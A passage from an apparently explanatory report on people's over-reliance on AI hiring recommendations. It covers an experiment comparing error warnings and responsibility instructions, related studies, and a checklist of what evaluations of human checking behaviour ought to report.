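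| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked because errors might occur (own rating, 1–5) | 3.00 | 4.03 | 3.00 |
| Checked because they felt responsible (own rating, 1–5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
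| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Quality of their decisions (own rating, 1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

Participants given the responsibility instructions agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible, but the log showed no significant increase in checking. The researchers had expected an increase, partly because Skitka and colleagues had found that making people responsible for their overall performance led them to check more.

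One explanation the researchers offer is that participants in any experiment expect someone to evaluate them, so even the group with basic instructions may have felt responsible. They also cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they decided, but not for the outcome. This second explanation fits less well because the instructions told participants they would have to explain their reasoning.

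For the first job, the responsibility group opened about two more detailed pages than the group with basic instructions, with a 95% interval from about four fewer to eight more. The responsibility instructions could therefore still have an effect as large as the warning's, which was about seven pages.

The warning had a clearer but inconsistent effect on checking. Warned participants opened significantly more detailed pages for the first job. For the second, the significant increase was in reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which contained none of the planted errors. The warned group also rated its decisions higher than the group with basic instructions did, but the applicants it chose were not significantly more suitable. All groups averaged more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement, so a harder task might have shown a benefit.

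Participants' ratings of their own decisions were only weakly related to how much they had checked. The number of detailed pages they opened correlated at 0.49 and 0.34 with the number of suitable applicants they chose for the two jobs, but at only 0.21 with their ratings of decision quality. Two of the four questions behind those ratings were about whether they had considered all the information and checked the dashboard, so we would expect a stronger correlation.

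Later experiments give little reason to rely on warnings alone. The stronger warning that Peters and Scharlau tested in 2025 did not clearly protect people from bad advice. *Check the box!* also suggests adding deliberate errors to a system and pointing them out when users miss them. Jones and colleagues' third experiment offers some support for this, because feedback made students less likely to follow an assistant that had always been wrong. But the feedback also made them more willing to follow one that had always been right, so an employer who used this method would have to keep adding errors.

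### What to report

Readers of an evaluation need enough detail to judge both measures and the comparison between them:

- How many errors the researchers planted, among how many correct recommendations, and how often unaided people got the same cases wrong.
- The exact wording of the questionnaire items, how the researchers scored them and when participants answered.
- The codebook, the number of decisions that two raters coded independently, and their agreement before adjudication, with separate figures for rare codes.
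- The reliability of both the questionnaire score and the behavioural score in this group of participants.
- The correlation between the two scores, with its 95% interval.
- The rule for interpreting a gap, which the researchers should fix before seeing the data. For the claims study, it could be: "If average felt control is at least 5 and excess over-reliance is at least 20 points, we will test whether handlers could see the evidence before we conclude that they misjudge their control."
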